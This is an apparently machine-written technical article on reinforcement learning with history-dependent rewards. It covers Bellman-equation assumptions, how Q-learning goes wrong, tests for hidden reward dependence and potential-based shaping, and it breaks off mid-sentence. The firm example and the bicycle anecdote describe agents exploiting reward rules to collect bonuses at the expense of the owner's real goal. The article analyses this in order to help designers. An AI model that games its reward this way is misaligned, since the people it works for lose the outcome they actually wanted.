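# Reinforcement learning with history-dependent rewards

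## What it means for a reward to depend on history

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to its next state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models.

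Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the reward for a step depends only on what happens in that step, but many rewards that people want to give also depend on what happened earlier. A manager's bonus may depend on beating last quarter's profit. A care robot should earn credit when a patient takes one pill every eight hours, and lose credit when the patient takes two in that time.

### States, returns and the Bellman equation

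Write $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ for the state, action and reward at step $t$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting: the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The return $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends, and that it amounts to assuming the interaction stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximizes only the immediate reward.

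The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of the next state $s'$ depends only on the current state and action, and the expected reward $R(s,a,s')$ depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward with this property is a Markov reward. The two properties together give a recursive formula for value, the Bellman equation, in three lines:

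$$
\begin{aligned}
V_\pi(s) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_t + \gamma G_{t+1} \mid s_t = s \,\right] && (1)\\
&= \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left( R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, G_{t+1} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ s_{t+1} = s' \,\right] \right) && (2)\\
&= \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left( R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s') \right) && (3)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line 2 contains the expected future return given the old state, the old action and the new state $s'$, while line 3 keeps only $s'$. This step is valid if, given $s'$, future rewards don't depend on anything earlier, the transitions are Markov, and the policy looks only at the current state. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh note at this step that past states and actions do not matter given the current state. Line 2 already makes a smaller version of the same assumption about rewards, since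 it treats the immediate reward $R(s,a,s')$ as one fixed number for each combination of state, action and next state.

Many algorithms turn the Bellman equation into an update rule. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and, after each step, moves one entry towards a target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha \times \text{target}$$

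Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The target contains an entry of the table, so the agent updates one estimate from another, which researchers call bootstrapping. In a finite MDP, the table converges to the values of the best policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

Policy-gradient methods work on the policy directly. They give it adjustable parameters $\theta$ and change them in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$. For episodes of finite length without discounting, that direction is

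$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The simplest version, REINFORCE, estimates the expectation from sampled episodes. The tutorial *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) works through it on a small grid. In this formula, $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards the agent actually received from step $t$ on, not a value estimate, so the formula does not need the step from line 2 to line 3. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the formula in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* for environments where observations and rewards may depend on the full history so far.

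### A bonus for beating last quarter

Suppose an agent runs a simple firm. Each quarter it picks H, which brings a profit of 3, or L, which brings a profit of 1. Its reward is the profit, plus a bonus of 5 if the profit is higher than last quarter's. The agent gets no bonus in the first quarter, as if the previous profit had been 3. The agent observes the same state every quarter.

| Action this quarter | Reward if last quarter's profit was 1 | Reward if last quarter's profit was 3 |
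|---|---|---|
| H (profit 3) | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 |
| L (profit 1) | 1 | 1 |

An agent that plays H, H, L, H earns 3, 3, 1, 8. In the second and fourth quarters, it observes the same state, takes the same action and reaches the same next state, but the reward is 3 in the second quarter and 8 in the fourth. The rewards are deterministic, so no function $R(s,a,s')$ can return both numbers. Using their average would not help much, because the average depends on how often L came before H, and therefore on the agent's policy.

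The example also shows what goes wrong between lines 2 and 3 of the Bellman equation. Suppose the agent picks H with probability $p$ every quarter, whatever came before. After an L, its expected reward next quarter is $8p + (1-p)$; after an H, it is $3p + (1-p)$. Expected rewards in later quarters are the same in both cases. The expected future return is therefore $5p$ higher after L than after H, but line 3 uses a single number, $V_\pi(s')$, for both because the next state is the same.

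### The formal model and its origin

The history at step $t$ is the full record so far, $h_t = (s_0, a_0, r_0, \dots, s_t)$. A history-dependent reward, often called a "non-Markovian reward" in the literature, also depends on earlier steps that the current state does not record. A non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP) keeps the Markov transitions $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of an MDP but replaces its reward function with one that takes the history as input. The best policy may then depend on the history too.

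The model goes back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). They thought the Markov assumption was often inappropriate, especially for rewards, because people frequently want to reward behaviour that extends over time. For example, a delivery might earn a reward only if it arrives within five steps, even though a late parcel ends up on the same doorstep. The researchers granted that a rich enough state could hold the necessary history, but said such states are hard to design by hand. They offered an algorithm that builds the states from a reward written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time.

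*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of an NMRDP with two states, $s_0$, where a certain fact is false, and $s_1$, where it is true. From $s_0$, action $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.1 and action $b$ with probability 0.5. From $s_1$, the agent can stay or go back. It earns a reward only the first time the fact becomes true. So in the sequence $s_0, s_0, s_1$ the agent earns a reward at the third state, while in $s_0, s_1, s_0, s_1$ it earns one at the second state but not at the fourth.

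Published definitions differ on whether the history includes actions, which matters for the profit bonus. Thiébaux and colleagues make the reward a function of the sequence of states. The firm's state never changes, so all its histories of the same length would be identical under this definition, and the reward could not express the bonus. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) uses sequences of states and actions, which is enough. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) writes the total reward as an ordinary Markov part plus a history-dependent part. For the firm, the profit of 1 or 3 is the Markov part, and the bonus of 0 or 5 is the history-dependent part.

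Whether a reward is history-dependent depends on the choice of state. The same bonus rule is history-dependent if the state omits last quarter's profit and Markov if the state includes it. Mathematically, then, the NMRDP is not a separate kind of problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the Markov assumption loses no generality in principle, since a state can always grow until it contains the entire past. But an agent usually comes with a fixed set of observations that somebody chose before writing the reward. A state that contains the entire past also grows at every step and almost never repeats, so the agent has almost no repeated visits from which to learn a table of values. The practical question is therefore how little of the past the state needs to include.

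### Late rewards and environments with a past

People easily mistake two other difficulties for a history-dependent reward.

A delayed reward arrives long after the actions that led to it, but it may still be Markov. In a board game that gives a reward of 1 for a winning move and 0 for every other move, the final position and last move determine the reward, so no record of the game is necessary. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) studies late rewards in an ordinary MDP with reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The Bellman equation still holds in this setting, but learning is slow because a late reward gives a weak and noisy signal about early decisions. In contrast, the profit bonus arrives in the same quarter that earns it, but the Bellman equation fails.

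Some rewards are both delayed and history-dependent. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025), a paper on partially observed problems, defines a delay of $k$ steps. The agent receives nothing for the first $k$ steps, then receives at each step the reward it earned $k$ steps earlier, and receives any outstanding rewards at the end. For example, suppose a firm's state never changes and its profits are paid out a quarter late. The reward then depends on last quarter's action, which the state does not show. A remedy for delay can also create history dependence. *RUDDER* (2018) moves delayed rewards back to the steps responsible for them, which requires a wider class of processes than MDPs, one in which rewards need not be Markov.

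The other difficulty arises when the environment's dynamics depend on history, meaning that the next state depends on earlier steps that the current state does not show. Kar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot. A user's "yes" means nothing without the question before it, and both the next utterance and the user's satisfaction depend on the whole conversation. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, distinguish two families of models. In reward machines, which are finite-state machines that read events and output rewards, only the reward depends on history. In regular decision processes, the history affects what happens next. They illustrate the difference with a freight route on which one late delivery may or may not make the next one late. Bacchus and colleagues considered only history-dependent rewards in 1996 and took up history-dependent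 dynamics a year later, as Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) note in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for telling the cases apart. In an NMRDP, past states and actions determine the extra information that the reward needs, and that information never affects the environment. The paper compares it to a spectator. Last quarter's profit passes the test because it changes the agent's reward and nothing else about the firm. The distinction is also useful in practice. Trapasso and colleagues point out that an agent can learn the transitions of such an environment once and reuse them however the reward depends on the past.

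### What a reward needs from the past

History-dependent rewards differ in what the agent would have to keep from the past to predict them, and that decides which methods are suitable.

The reward often depends on a number from the history, such as last quarter's profit, a record high that the agent must beat, or a running total that it must bring over some threshold. Early and colleagues built a test task called Charger, in which the agent moves about a square and observes only its own position. Each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to a charge, which reaches its maximum of 1 after 50 steps. Each step in a treasure zone gives a reward equal to the current charge, so the same spot can give anything from 0 to 1. In their Timer task, the number is the time, and the treasure zone gives a reward of $-1$ per step for the first 50 steps and $+1$ per step after that.

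Other rewards depend on which events have happened and in what order. Gaon and Brafman describe a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not had it yet. They also describe a reward for serving food when the diner's hands were washed beforehand and nothing has dirtied them since. Here the agent needs to know only which of a few situations it is in, such as "order open" or "no order open", rather than a quantity. The Key task of Early and colleagues simplifies Charger to this form. The treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the key zone and 0 otherwise.

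The boundary between numbers and events is not sharp. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward for reaching a goal within $k$ steps of a request, which depends on both an event and a count. The firm's previous profit is a number, but it has only two possible values, so it could be recorded just as well as one of two situations. That would not work as well if profits could be any sum in dollars and cents.

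The hardest rewards to pin down come from a human judge's impression of a whole episode. Early and colleagues mention judges' scores for a gymnastics routine, satisfaction ratings from an owner whose mood depends on the day so far, and star ratings for a holiday. Psychologists have found that people do not rate an experience by adding up its moments; the high point and the ending count for too much, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. Early and colleagues model such a judge with a hidden quantity $m_t$ that changes as the episode unfolds and colours each new assessment:

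$$G = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, m_{t+1}), \qquad m_{t+1} = \delta(m_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Numbers and events fit the same formula. With the profit bonus, $m_t$ would hold the profits of the last two quarters, and the update rule $\delta$ would add the new one and discard the oldest. With a human judge, however, nobody has written down $R$ or $\delta$, and the judge may be unable to say what they are. The mathematics is the same whether the hidden quantity is in the judge's mind or in some part of the world that only the judge can see. How well the formula describes real people is less certain, since Early and colleagues ran their experiments with artificial judges whose rules they had programmed.

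## Recognising the problem and what it does to learning

The damage a history-dependent reward does to learning is easy to miss, because Q-learning still settles on a table of values and the agent still acts on them. The example of the firm with the profit bonus is small enough that we can work out the damage by hand.

### Q-learning on the firm

Take a discount factor of 0.9 and an agent without memory, whose table has just two entries, $Q(H)$ and $Q(L)$. Suppose it explores by tossing a fair coin each quarter. Half of its H quarters then follow an L and pay 8, and the other half follow an H and pay 3, which makes 5.5 on average. L always pays 1. Q-learning settles where each entry equals its average target:

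$$Q(H) = 5.5 + 0.9\max\{Q(H), Q(L)\}, \qquad Q(L) = 1 + 0.9\max\{Q(H), Q(L)\}$$

H has the higher average reward and both actions lead to the same state, so $Q(H)$ is the larger entry. Therefore $Q(H) = 5.5/(1-0.9) = 55$ and $Q(L) = 1 + 0.9 \times 55 = 50.5$.

Once the agent stops exploring, it plays H every quarter. That earns 3 a quarter, which is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$, or 35 if the previous quarter was an L. No policy could earn 55. Even the best one, which uses memory, is worth about 47 at its most favourable moment. The average of 5.5 included bonuses that H earned because the coin tosses had sometimes chosen L the quarter before, and those bonuses end when the agent stops playing L.

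The agent could instead explore less, tossing the coin in 10% of quarters and playing its preferred action in the rest. If it prefers H, it plays L in 5% of quarters, the average reward for H is $0.05 \times 8 + 0.95 \times 3 = 3.25$, and $Q(H)$ falls to 32.5. In general, if the agent plays H with probability $q$ while exploring, the average reward for H is $8 - 5q$ and $Q(H) = 80 - 50q$.

| Exploration | Share of H | Average reward for H | $Q(H)$ | $Q(L)$ |
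|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss every quarter | 50% | 5.5 | 55 | 50.5 |
| 10% random actions | 95% | 3.25 | 32.5 | 30.25 |
| Fading to none | near 100% | near 3 | near 30 | near 28 |

In an ordinary finite MDP, exploration affects how quickly Q-learning gets to the right values, but not what those values are. Here the values themselves depend on how the agent explored. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved the general rule. Let $X$ be what the agent observes and $s$ the true state behind it. If the agent follows a fixed exploration policy $\mu$ that tries every action, Q-learning converges to the solution of

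$$Q(X,a) = \sum_s P_\mu(s \mid X,a)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{X'} P(X' \mid s,a)\max_{a'} Q(X',a')\Big]$$

The term $P_\mu(s \mid X,a)$ is the long-run fraction of times the true state is $s$ when the agent observes $X$ and takes action $a$. For the firm, the true state is last quarter's profit, and the coin tosses make its two possible levels equally likely. A different exploration policy gives different fractions, and so different values.

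In the firm, H stays ahead of L by $7 - 5q$, which is never less than 2, so the agent learns the same policy however it explores. In other problems, exploration can affect which policy the agent learns. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, ran Q-learning on a process whose six states the agent could distinguish only as two groups. They ran it three times, changing only the fixed exploration policy. The learned policies had values of 0, 1.064 and 2.633, and the last is the best that any deterministic memoryless policy can achieve on that process.

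Sinha and colleagues also give an upper limit on the loss, which for the firm is $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in predicting the immediate reward. Under coin tossing, that error is $8 - 5.5 = 2.5$, so the limit is 50. The actual loss is about 13, so the limit holds but is too loose to be of much use here.

Later work has extended the convergence results to more settings, but the limits the algorithms converge to are no better. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) gives a convergence theorem for a broad class of non-Markovian environments. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves convergence for soft Q-learning, which keeps some randomness in the policy, but notes that a general non-Markovian environment lacks the structure needed to bound the remaining gap. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021)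 identifies a class of non-Markovian problems in which Q-learning does work, those where all histories that look alike to the agent have the same optimal action values. The firm's problem does not meet this condition, because H is worth 5 more after an L than after an H.

### The best an agent can do without memory

Suppose the agent plays H with probability $q$ every quarter, whatever came before. When it plays H it earns $8 - 5q$ on average, and otherwise it earns 1. Its average reward per quarter is

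$$q(8 - 5q) + (1 - q) = 1 + 7q - 5q^2$$

The average reward per quarter is highest at $q = 0.7$, where the agent earns 3.45. Always playing H, the policy that Q-learning finds, earns 3. Alternating L and H earns 1 and 8 in turn, or 4.5 on average, but a memoryless policy cannot alternate because it cannot treat two quarters differently when they look the same. The best memoryless policy therefore earns 23% less than alternating, and the Q-learning policy earns a third less.

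The gap can be much larger. Singh and colleagues describe a process with one observation and two actions in which the agent in effect earns $R$ for switching actions and $-R$ for repeating one. An agent that always picks the same action earns $R$ at most once and $-R$ on every step after that. Choosing by coin toss earns zero on average, and alternating earns $R$ on every step after the first. These gaps grow without limit as $R$ increases. A method built for MDPs can therefore do far worse even when the problem is only slightly non-Markovian.

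A random policy can therefore beat every deterministic one, which never happens in an MDP. Littman also showed that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites this result but adds that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observed problems.

A clock is a simple substitute for memory, since the firm could play L in odd quarters and H in even ones. Sinha and colleagues built a version of Q-learning that keeps a separate table for each position in a repeating cycle. In their six-state process, the best two-step cycle is worth 6.793, against 2.633 without a cycle, but the algorithm found it with only one of the three exploration policies they tried. In the firm example, a clock would not help Q-learning, because the clock advances whichever action the agent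 picks. L still gets no credit for next quarter's bonus, so H's value stays at least 2 above L's in both tables.

### Bootstrapping, policy gradients and old data

Bootstrapping causes the missing credit for L. The target uses the same next-state value after L as after H, so the bonus that L makes possible appears only a quarter later, in the average for H.

*An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* (Pendrith and McGarity, 1997) uses a two-step example to show that this can drive an agent away from a good policy it already has. The agent chooses action 0 or 1 in state A, receives no reward, moves to state B and chooses again. The final reward depends on both choices.

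| Choice in A | Choice in B | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best policy chooses action 1 in both A and B. But both actions in A lead to B with no reward, so one-step Q-learning gives them equal values and the agent comes to pick them equally often. In B, action 0 then earns 0.5 on average and action 1 earns 0, so the agent switches to action 0 there and ends up earning 1 or 0, even if it started from the best policy. This happens at every discount factor. The example also confirmed a conjecture by Singh and colleagues that Q-learning would not always find the best deterministic memoryless policy.

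Pendrith and McGarity then asked when a best memoryless policy is stable, meaning that an agent that already follows it and estimates values correctly by its own method has no reason to change. They proved that it is stable if the agent learns from full, undiscounted returns. They found counterexamples for discounted returns, for one-step Q-learning and for every method that mixes some bootstrapping into the return. Stability does not guarantee that the agent will find a best policy, however. In the table above, choosing 0 both times is also stable under full returns, because changing either choice alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0 or −2.

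Policy gradients with full returns avoid the false values, and Kar and colleagues' theorem covers rewards that depend on history. In the firm, playing L now raises next quarter's expected reward by $5q$. Without discounting, the advantage of H over L is therefore $(7 - 5q) - 5q = 7 - 10q$. This is positive below $q = 0.7$ and negative above, so in long episodes the policy settles close to a 70% chance of H. The gradient estimate is unbiased, but it can only improve the policy it is given. A policy that cannot observe the past cannot alternate between H and L, so more training will not raise its average reward per quarter from 3.45 to 4.5.

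Many policy-gradient programs blend full returns with learned value estimates. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the blend, from one-step bootstrapping at $\lambda = 0$ to full returns at $\lambda = 1$. With a discount of 0.9 and a value function whose only input is the firm's constant state, the advantage of H becomes $7 - 5q - 4.5\lambda q$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the policy settles at $q \approx 0.75$, which loses little reward. Below $\lambda \approx 0.44$ the advantage is positive for every $q$, and the agent ends up always playing H, as in Q-learning.

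Keeping Q-learning's policy random is a less reliable fix. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, count the ability to end in a random policy as a big advantage of regularized Q-learning, which includes soft Q-learning. In the firm, however, the amount of randomness depends on $\beta$, which the programmer chooses. After coin-toss exploration, H's Q-value is 4.5 higher than L's, and soft Q-learning plays H with probability $1/(1 + e^{-4.5\beta})$. With $\beta = 1$ that is 99%. It would be 70% only if the programmer happened to set $\beta$ to about 0.19.

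Old data also causes problems when rewards depend on history. Many programs store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. This is sound in an MDP, because the expected reward for a given transition is the same whichever policy produced it. Suppose the firm's buffer holds equal numbers of quarters from the coin-tossing phase and from the phase with 10% random actions. The average reward for H in the buffer is then about 4.03, and $Q(H)$ comes out near 40. That value is wrong for both phases, and it changes as new quarters replace old ones.

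### Testing for a history-dependent reward

The easiest test is to search the logged data for two records with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. Hyde and Santos (2024) call this a reward conflict in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, and their program then infers what in the history explains the conflicts. In the firm example, a conflict appears once the agent has played H both after an L and after an H. An agent that always plays H would never see one, so the data must include some exploration.

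A conflict can have causes other than history dependence. The reward may be random but still Markov. Someone may have changed the reward rule partway through the log. If the states are continuous, exact repeats are rare, and grouping similar states can create conflicts between states that differ.

Comparing two regression models helps distinguish a noisy reward from one that depends on history. The first predicts the reward from the current state, action and next state, and the second also uses states, actions and rewards from earlier steps. Their errors are compared on held-out data. With coin-toss exploration, the model without history predicts 5.5 for H and 1 for L, with a mean squared error of 3.125. Adding last quarter's action can reduce the error to zero, but only if the model allows that action to affect the reward in H quarters and not in L quarters. A linear model that adds the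 effects of the two actions only halves the error, to about 1.56.

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a two-stage version of this idea on observations rather than rewards. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Linear regressions then predict the forest's errors, with and without two earlier steps as inputs, and the score is the fraction by which the earlier steps reduce the remaining error. Mysore added noise that was correlated over time to 16 combinations of control task and learning algorithm. The score rose reliably with the correlation in 7 of them. In 8 it moved the wrong way, mostly in small tasks where the forest had already learned the pattern that the second stage was meant to find. A low score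 is therefore weak evidence that history does not matter. The published score would also miss the firm's problem, because the firm's observation never changes. A test for history-dependent rewards has to predict the reward instead.

Purely independent noise should not make earlier steps useful for prediction. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same for noise in the observations of CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Independent noise lowered returns substantially but created little dependence on earlier steps, whereas correlated noise and hiding the pole's rotation speed both created such dependence. Correlated noise in a reward can therefore be mistaken for history dependence. If past rewards improve the prediction but past states and actions alone do not, correlated noise is the more likely cause.

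Formal statistical tests can also detect the problem. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, applied two of them to eight weeks of hourly data from six diabetes patients. The actions were insulin doses, and the reward depended on blood glucose. Both tests rejected the hypothesis that one, two or three hours of data were enough to predict what came next, but neither rejected it for four hours. A policy learned from four hours of data had an estimated return of −52.6, against −90.8 with one hour. Ten hours gave −59.6, since irrelevant history makes learning noisier. The tests look at rewards and next observations together, so we cannot tell from a rejection which of them depends on the past. Here the dynamics are more likely to be the source, because the reward was calculated from glucose, which the agent observed.

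Change over time can also look like memory in a regression. If bonuses became more generous halfway through the log, recent rewards would help to predict the next one even though nothing depended on the agent's past actions. Shi treats the absence of such change as a separate assumption, stationarity, under which the same observation and action have the same consequences at any time. Fitting the model separately to early and late data helps to distinguish memory from change over time. In the firm, H after L pays 8 in both halves, which suggests memory.

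The next test is to change the exploration rate, retrain and see whether the values change. In the firm, $Q(H)$ drops from 55 to 32.5. The test suits methods like Q-learning, whose values in an MDP should not depend on exploration. Methods that estimate the value of the exploring policy itself should give different values anyway. Even with Q-learning, the values may change because training stopped too early or because the agent rarely tried some actions. With a neural network, they may also change because the network fits the most visited states most closely, and exploration changes which states those are. Hidden state in the environment's dynamics would also change the values, so this test alone cannot show that the reward is the cause.

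A final test compares the return the agent predicts with the discounted rewards it collects when it follows its learned policy without exploring. After coin-toss exploration, the firm's agent predicts 55 and earns 30. The training error would not have revealed this, because at 55 the prediction errors average out to zero. *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) splits the squared error into the part due to wrong average values and the part due to the spread of the targets. In the firm, only the spread remains, and it looks like ordinary randomness. The paper uses the total squared error to choose what an agent should remember, keeping a piece of history if it lowers the error enough to justify a larger table.

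Predictions can exceed returns for other reasons too. Q-learning takes the maximum of noisy estimates, which tends to push values up even in an MDP, and a neural network may fit badly. More seriously, the policy can be poor even when the gap is small. As exploration fades, the firm's $Q(H)$ approaches 30, exactly what always playing H earns, yet the agent still misses the 4.5 a quarter that alternating would earn.

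A sharper test compares two value estimates for the same policy, one from one-step bootstrapping and one from full returns. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) proved that the two agree in every MDP, and that if they differ under any policy, they differ under almost every policy. For a firm that keeps tossing coins, bootstrapping gives values of 34.75 for H and 30.25 for L, while full returns give about 33.6 and 31.4. The estimates need to be compared for each action separately, because both methods average 32.5 across the two actions. The theorem assumes that both estimates have converged, so unfinished training can make them differ even in an MDP.

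Even this test misses some problems. Allen and colleagues describe a task called Parity Check, in which the agent sees two colours one after the other and must then choose a direction according to whether they match. Without memory, every observation has an expected return of zero under both methods, so the estimates agree even though the agent needs to remember the colours. Giving the agent a single bit of memory with randomly chosen update rules almost always made the estimates differ. In a true MDP, they would have agreed even with the extra bit.

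## Checking what the history-dependent bonus pays for

In the firm, giving the agent a memory after a test has shown that its reward depends on history would make things worse for an owner who wants profit. An agent with memory learns to alternate L and H, which raises its average reward from 3 to 4.5 per quarter but lowers the firm's average profit from 3 to 2.

### More reward, less profit

The average reward splits into profit and bonus as follows.

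| Policy | Average profit | Average bonus | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always H | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| H with probability 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| Alternating L and H | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Every gain in reward comes with a loss of profit. If the bonus were real money, the owner of the alternating firm would pay a bonus of 2.5 each quarter on a profit of 2.

The firm's setup has two separate faults. The agent's reward depends on last quarter's profit, which the agent cannot observe, and the bonus rule rewards a rise in profit when the owner wants profit to be high. Adding memory fixes only the first fault. Without memory, Q-learning always plays H, which is best for profit, so the first fault protects the owner from the second. An engineer who adds memory will see the reward go up by half and may well think the problem is solved, so it is worth logging profit separately from reward.

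Whether the bonus rule is a fault depends on whom the agent works for. If the agent advises a manager who collects the bonus, alternating is the right policy, and the agent should have the memory it needs to learn to do so.

A simple check in a small problem is to compute the best policy for an agent that remembers everything, then measure how well that policy does on whatever the owner cares about. If an agent that always chooses H chooses L once instead, it loses 2 in reward now and gets the bonus next quarter. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of $B$ makes this worthwhile if $0.9B > 2$, which means $B$ must be above about 2.22. A bonus of 2 would leave always choosing H as the best policy, even though the reward would still depend on history in the same way.

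### Bonuses that cancel out

Some history-dependent bonuses cannot change the best policy, because their terms cancel when we add them up. Suppose the firm pays $c$ times the change in profit, with a deduction when profit falls. Let $y_t$ be the profit in quarter $t$, and $y_{-1}$ the profit before the agent starts. The discounted sum of the bonuses is

$$\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t c\,(y_t - y_{t-1}) = c\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t y_t \;-\; c\,y_{-1}$$

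Each quarter's profit appears twice, once as that quarter's result and once as the standard for the next quarter. The second appearance is subtracted and has an extra factor of $\gamma$ because it comes a quarter later, so only a share $1-\gamma$ of the profit remains. The last term is a constant that the agent cannot influence. For any positive $c$, the agent's return is therefore a positive multiple of discounted profit, minus a constant, so a policy with more discounted profit always has a higher return.

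With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 2.5$, a rise in profit from 1 to 3 adds 5 to the reward, as in the original rule, but a fall from 3 to 1 now subtracts 5. The return is 1.25 times discounted profit, minus 7.5. Always playing H still earns 30, while alternating from L earns about 16.8, compared with about 43.2 under the original rule. The designer could also drop the bonus and use 1.25 times the profit as the reward. That reward is Markov and ranks all policies in the same order, so the agent needs no memory.

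The original bonus for beating last quarter is the same rule without the deductions. The agent can collect 5 for the same rise repeatedly by letting profit fall in between. A deduction smaller than the bonus can prevent this. Playing L and then H gains the agent $-2 - d + 0.9 \times 5$ compared with playing H twice, where $d$ is the deduction for a fall, so any deduction of 2.5 or more makes always H the best policy. If profits could take many values, a fixed bonus for any rise would also allow the agent to let profit fall a long way once and then collect the bonus for a series of tiny rises.

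Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general theorem about such cancellation in 1999. They studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to help an agent learn faster. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, which is the same gap in the rules that the alternating firm exploits. The bicycle learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

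The remedy is to give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to add to each step the reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, these additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value from state $s$ therefore shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so the best policy doesn't change. In an undiscounted problem, if the bicycle gains 3 for a step towards the goal, it must lose 3 for the step back.

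Suppose the state includes last quarter's profit and the potential is $c$ times that profit. The shaping reward is then $c(\gamma y_t - y_{t-1})$, and the profit-change bonus $c(y_t - y_{t-1})$ equals this plus a remainder of $c(1-\gamma)y_t$. The remainder does no harm here because the owner wants profit anyway. If the main reward were customer satisfaction, the remainder would act as a small, steady reward for profit and could change the best policy.

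The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If no potential can produce an added reward $F$, then for some environment and some main reward, $F$ makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal. No potential can produce the bonus for beating last quarter. The bonus is zero when profit stays at 1 or stays at 3, so the potentials at 1 and 3 must both be zero, and then the rise from 1 to 3 could not pay 5. The converse guarantees only that some environment exists where the optimal policies become suboptimal, so a particular bonus can still be harmless, as a bonus of 2 would be for the firm.

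*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of visited states. But an agent that cannot observe what the potential depends on may still learn the wrong policy. Suppose the designer in the firm example adds a shaping reward with a potential of $-2$ times last quarter's profit. Always playing H remains best, by the cancellation above. But the shaping reward is 3.6 lower after H than after L, and the agent recovers the difference only in the next quarter, through a potential it cannot observe. One-step Q-learning without memory therefore values H at $2 - 3.6 = -1.6$ relative to L and learns to play L forever. An agent that remembers last quarter's profit, or one that learns from full returns, would avoid this mistake.

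### Targets that follow results

Many real bonuses compare a result with a target that moves gradually, and not simply with the last result. Suppose the bonus is $b(y_t - q_t)$, where $q_t$ is the target, and the target moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards each new result:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \lambda\,(y_t - q_t)$$

An extra unit of result today earns $b$ now. It also raises the next target by $\lambda$, the one after by $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on, with each rise lowering a later bonus. The net value of the extra unit is

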